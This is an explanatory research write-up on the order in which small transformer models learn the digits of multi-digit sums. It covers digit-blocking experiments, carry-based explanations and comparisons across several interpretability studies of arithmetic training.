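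The order in which the model learns the digits could in principle be an artifact of the measurement. In plain output, the model writes the thousands digit first and uses it as input for the rest, so an early mistake could spoil the later digits. In reversed output, any such effect would favour the units digit, but the model still learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last. The drops in loss were also sharper in reversed output than in plain output.

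Reverse output slowed training, which is surprising given earlier work. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that a model of the same size learned addition from fewer examples with reverse output, and never reached full accuracy with plain output. They argued that reverse output gives the model a simpler function to learn, because the leading digit depends on every digit of both addends. However, they measured how many different examples the model needed, while Zhao and colleagues gave their model a million examples and counted training steps. Lee and colleagues also balanced their data so that sums with few and many carries were equally common. The two results are compatible, since a model can need fewer different examples but more training steps.

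Zhao and colleagues found the same top-down order in most of their variants:

- They wrote the answer digits in two scrambled orders, and reversed the digits within each addend.
- They packed many sums into one training sequence, tried two more random seeds, and had the model always pick its most probable digit instead of sampling.
- They trained models with 20 million and 100 million parameters, which needed more steps.
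- They fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters that had already trained on ordinary text. It got no sums right beforehand and was still making mistakes after 200,000 steps.
- They trained the standard model on two addends instead of four, with both plain and reverse output.

The last variant matters most for Nanda's puzzle, since it shows that the order does not depend on having four addends.

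Two changes to the architecture did affect how the models learned the digits. Zhao and colleagues trained an encoder-only variant, in which every position can attend to all the text so far, not just to earlier positions. With reverse output, it began learning the digits in the usual order, but its error on the units digit later fell below its error on the tens digit. They also replaced the standard position encoding, which gives each position its own vector, with two encodings based on the distance between tokens (rotary embeddings and T5-style biases). These models learned the thousands, hundreds and tens digits in that order but had not learned the units digit after more than two million steps, and it is unclear why.

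When Zhao and colleagues trained a transformer to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit, it learned the units digit early while also working down from the leading digit. So transformers do not simply learn larger place values first. The information argument can explain the difference from addition. Knowing one input digit does not help predict the units digit of a sum, but it does help with a product, because an even factor makes the answer even.

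*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports a similar pattern for products of two four-digit numbers. With spaced-out digits, the model learned the two outermost digits of the answer first and the middle ones last, in the same order across seeds. This order matches the number of pairs of input digits that feed directly into each answer digit, which is one at either end and four in the middle. But when two numbers are added, every column has just one pair of digits, so such a count cannot explain why a model learns the hundreds before the units.

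### Earlier evidence for the same order

Xu, Zhao and colleagues had already reported higher digits coming first in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024). They trained six-layer models to add two numbers with reverse output, using 100,000 sums in which at least one addend had the full four or five digits. They scored each answer digit by *R*², a measure of fit that penalizes near misses less than large errors. The models trained on four-digit numbers and those trained on five-digit numbers both made progress on the top two answer digits before the others. This is close to Nanda's informal observation, despite the reversed output order, and agrees with Gopalani and Hu's reverse-output model, which learned the leading digit first.

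Xu and colleagues are not entirely consistent, however. Elsewhere in the study, while discussing how models handle numbers shorter than those they trained on, they write that the model learns the top two positions last. Perhaps the models soon found roughly the right values for the top digits but took longest to get them exactly right in every case.

They also found almost no correlation between the *R*² scores of different digits, and took this as a sign that the model learns the digits independently. This is weak evidence. Even if learning one digit makes the next one learnable, the correlation can be low because the first may have stopped improving by the time the second begins. To distinguish this gating from independence, an experimenter has to interfere with one digit and watch the others.

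### Blocking one digit

Zhao and colleagues altered the training in two ways, both using sums of four numbers. In the first, they replaced one digit of every training answer with a random digit, which made that digit impossible to learn. In the second, they kept the correct answers but left one digit out of the loss, so the model received no training signal for it.

| Output | Digit blocked | Method | What happened to the other digits |
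|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | Thousands | Random digits | Hundreds, tens and units stayed near chance |
| Reverse | Hundreds | Random digits | Tens error stayed above 20%; the model did not learn the units |
| Reverse | Tens | Random digits | The model learned all the others |
| Reverse | Units | Random digits | The model learned all the others |
| Plain | Thousands | Random digits | Hundreds, tens and units stayed at chance |
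| Plain | Hundreds | Random digits | Tens took about 125,000 steps instead of 25,000; units about 200,000 instead of 40,000 |
| Reverse | Thousands | No loss | Hundreds, tens and units stayed near 90% error |
| Reverse | Hundreds | No loss | Tens and units stayed near 90% error; thousands improved but remained poor |

When the model writes its output in reverse, the thousands digit comes last, so the model never has it as an input when predicting the other three digits. Randomising the thousands digit therefore takes no information away from those predictions. The harm must come through the weights, meaning that something the model learns in order to predict the thousands digit also helps it learn the others.

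Two results count against the idea that random answers might drown out the signal from the other digits by producing random weight updates. In the runs with random tens or units digits, the labels were at least as noisy, but the model still learned everything else. More directly, removing the loss on the thousands digit added no noise, and the three lower digits still stayed near 90 per cent error for all 800,000 steps.

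The last row of the table seems to show a dependence in the opposite direction, since the model did worse on the thousands digit when the hundreds digit was left out of the loss. This may be a side effect of the test. In reverse output, the model writes the hundreds digit just before the thousands digit. Without training on the hundreds digit, it could write anything there, and then had to predict the thousands digit from an input unlike those it had seen in training.

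The experiments support gating by the leading digit, but they do not show a strict chain in which the model must learn each digit before the next. The model learned the units digit without the tens digit. With plain output and without the hundreds digit, the model took about five times as long to learn the tens and units digits, but it still learned them.

### What the leading digit supplies

Zhao and colleagues attribute gating to carries, because learning one digit gives the model the carry that makes the next digit learnable. This explanation can also accommodate results where one digit is blocked. In four-addend sums, the carry out of the units column averages 1.35, and the tens column's sum modulo 10 is equally likely to be any digit. The units carry therefore changes the carry into the hundreds column in about 13.5 per cent of sums. When the tens digit is random, the model can still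 get some signal about the units carry from the hundreds digit. Likewise, when the hundreds digit is random, the thousands digit contains a weak signal about the carry out of the tens column. There is no higher digit to replace the thousands digit. This would explain why blocking the thousands digit does the most damage, and why blocking the hundreds digit in plain output only causes a delay. It fits the last row of the table less well, because the tens digit stayed near chance there.

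Another possibility is that training on the thousands digit teaches the model something more general. To predict that digit, the model must attend to the addends and represent their digits by size, so that an 8 raises the total more than a 3 does. Both abilities might help with every column, whether or not the model has learned any particular carry. This is plausible because supplying trained embeddings and attention weights nearly removed the plateau in Gopalani and Hu's experiments on a simpler task. But this general knowledge cannot be enough by itself, because the model trained with loss on the thousands digit and none on the hundreds digit did not learn the tens or units.

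The written answers of the four-addend model also suggest that it first estimated the total and then refined the estimate. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the model's answers from the correct totals at several stages of training with reverse output. The differences formed a rough bell curve around zero, which narrowed as training went on, even while the model was still getting many lower digits wrong. But refinement alone does not explain how the model learned the units digit when the tens digit was random, because an estimate too coarse to give the tens digit would not help with the units digit.

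Two experiments with written working help to separate these ideas. In one format, the model grouped the digits by column before giving its answer, as in 100(3 + 1 + 3 + 9) + 10(4 + 0 + 8 + 0) + 1(9 + 2 + 2 + 7) = 1740. It learned in about 10,000 steps instead of the usual 60,000 or so, but still learned the digits in order from thousands to ones. In the other format, the model also wrote out the column totals, 100(16) + 10(12) + 1(20), before the answer. Learning then took only about 1,000 steps. The model still learned the thousands digit first, but the other three almost together.

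The two formats group the digits in the same way, so the grouping cannot explain why the model learned the three lower digits together. Only the second format makes the model write each column's total. The 2 in 20 is the units column's local carry, and the model writes it before the 0. It can therefore learn that carry directly, without first learning a higher answer digit. The carry explanation would predict this, although learning was so fast in this run that small gaps between the digits may have been hard to see.

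### Gated or semi-independent?

These results seem to conflict with Quirke and Barez's conclusion that their model learned the digits "semi-independently", partly because that word can describe either how the model computes the digits or how it learned to. They based their conclusion on the loss curves and the finished model, but a model can end up with separate computations that it could not have learned separately. Their evidence therefore does not rule out gating, but Zhao and colleagues' evidence does not establish that gating occurred in Quirke and Barez's model, because the two set-ups differ in several ways.

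The number of addends is probably the most important difference. With four addends, a model that combines only three of the digits in the units column still has no information about the units digit of the answer, because the fourth digit could make it anything. Its error doesn't fall until it combines all four. With two addends it has to combine only two digits, which should be much easier to learn without help from another digit. Runs with other position encodings show that the four-addend models were sometimes close to failing even without interference. Blocking the leading digit may have extended an already long plateau past the end of the experiment. Zhao and colleagues checked the learning order with two addends, but they ran the blocking tests only with four.

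Depth may also matter, because a six-layer model can work out a carry in one layer and use it for several answer digits in later layers. Quirke and Barez's one-layer model has no later attention layer to pass a carry on, so learning the leading digit would help less with learning the others, though they still share weights. Zhao and colleagues did not test this, because their smallest addition model had six layers.

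The choice of measure seems less important. Error rates miss some of what a loss curve shows. For instance, a model could become better at telling likely digits from unlikely ones without getting many more answers right. Measuring error rates instead of loss might therefore shift the apparent time of a drop or hide a small one. But it could not hide successful base addition, which would get every units digit right. With the thousands digit blocked, the error on the units digit stayed near 90 per cent.

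Nanda's observation that the learning order varies between runs is harder to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' results, since all three of their seeds gave the same order. But those runs added four numbers. For sums of two numbers, the evidence appears to be one run with each output order, and the answers had only four digits. Once the model has learned the top two, only the tens and units remain. If either were equally likely to come first, both runs would still put the tens first one time in four. Nanda's sums leave four digits after the top two, which the model could learn in 24 different orders. Both sets of results could be right if the model reliably learns the top digits first and the order of the rest depends on the set-up.

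Quirke and Barez's loss curves give some support to that view. They report that once their model learned to compute the units digit, its loss on that digit always fell quickly to the lowest level and was the least noisy. At the end of training it was below the losses on the tens, hundreds and thousands digits. This order is not strictly top-down, and it resembles the result from the encoder-only model, where the units digit overtook the tens.

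No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the per-digit curves in one-layer models with two addends, or blocked a digit in such a model. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) come closest in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, the latest version of their work on 46 models. They found that their addition models were not sensitive to the random seed, but they left the one-layer model out of that comparison and did not report the order in which the models learned the digits. They have published training-loss records for 53 models, so their data may already contain part of the answer.
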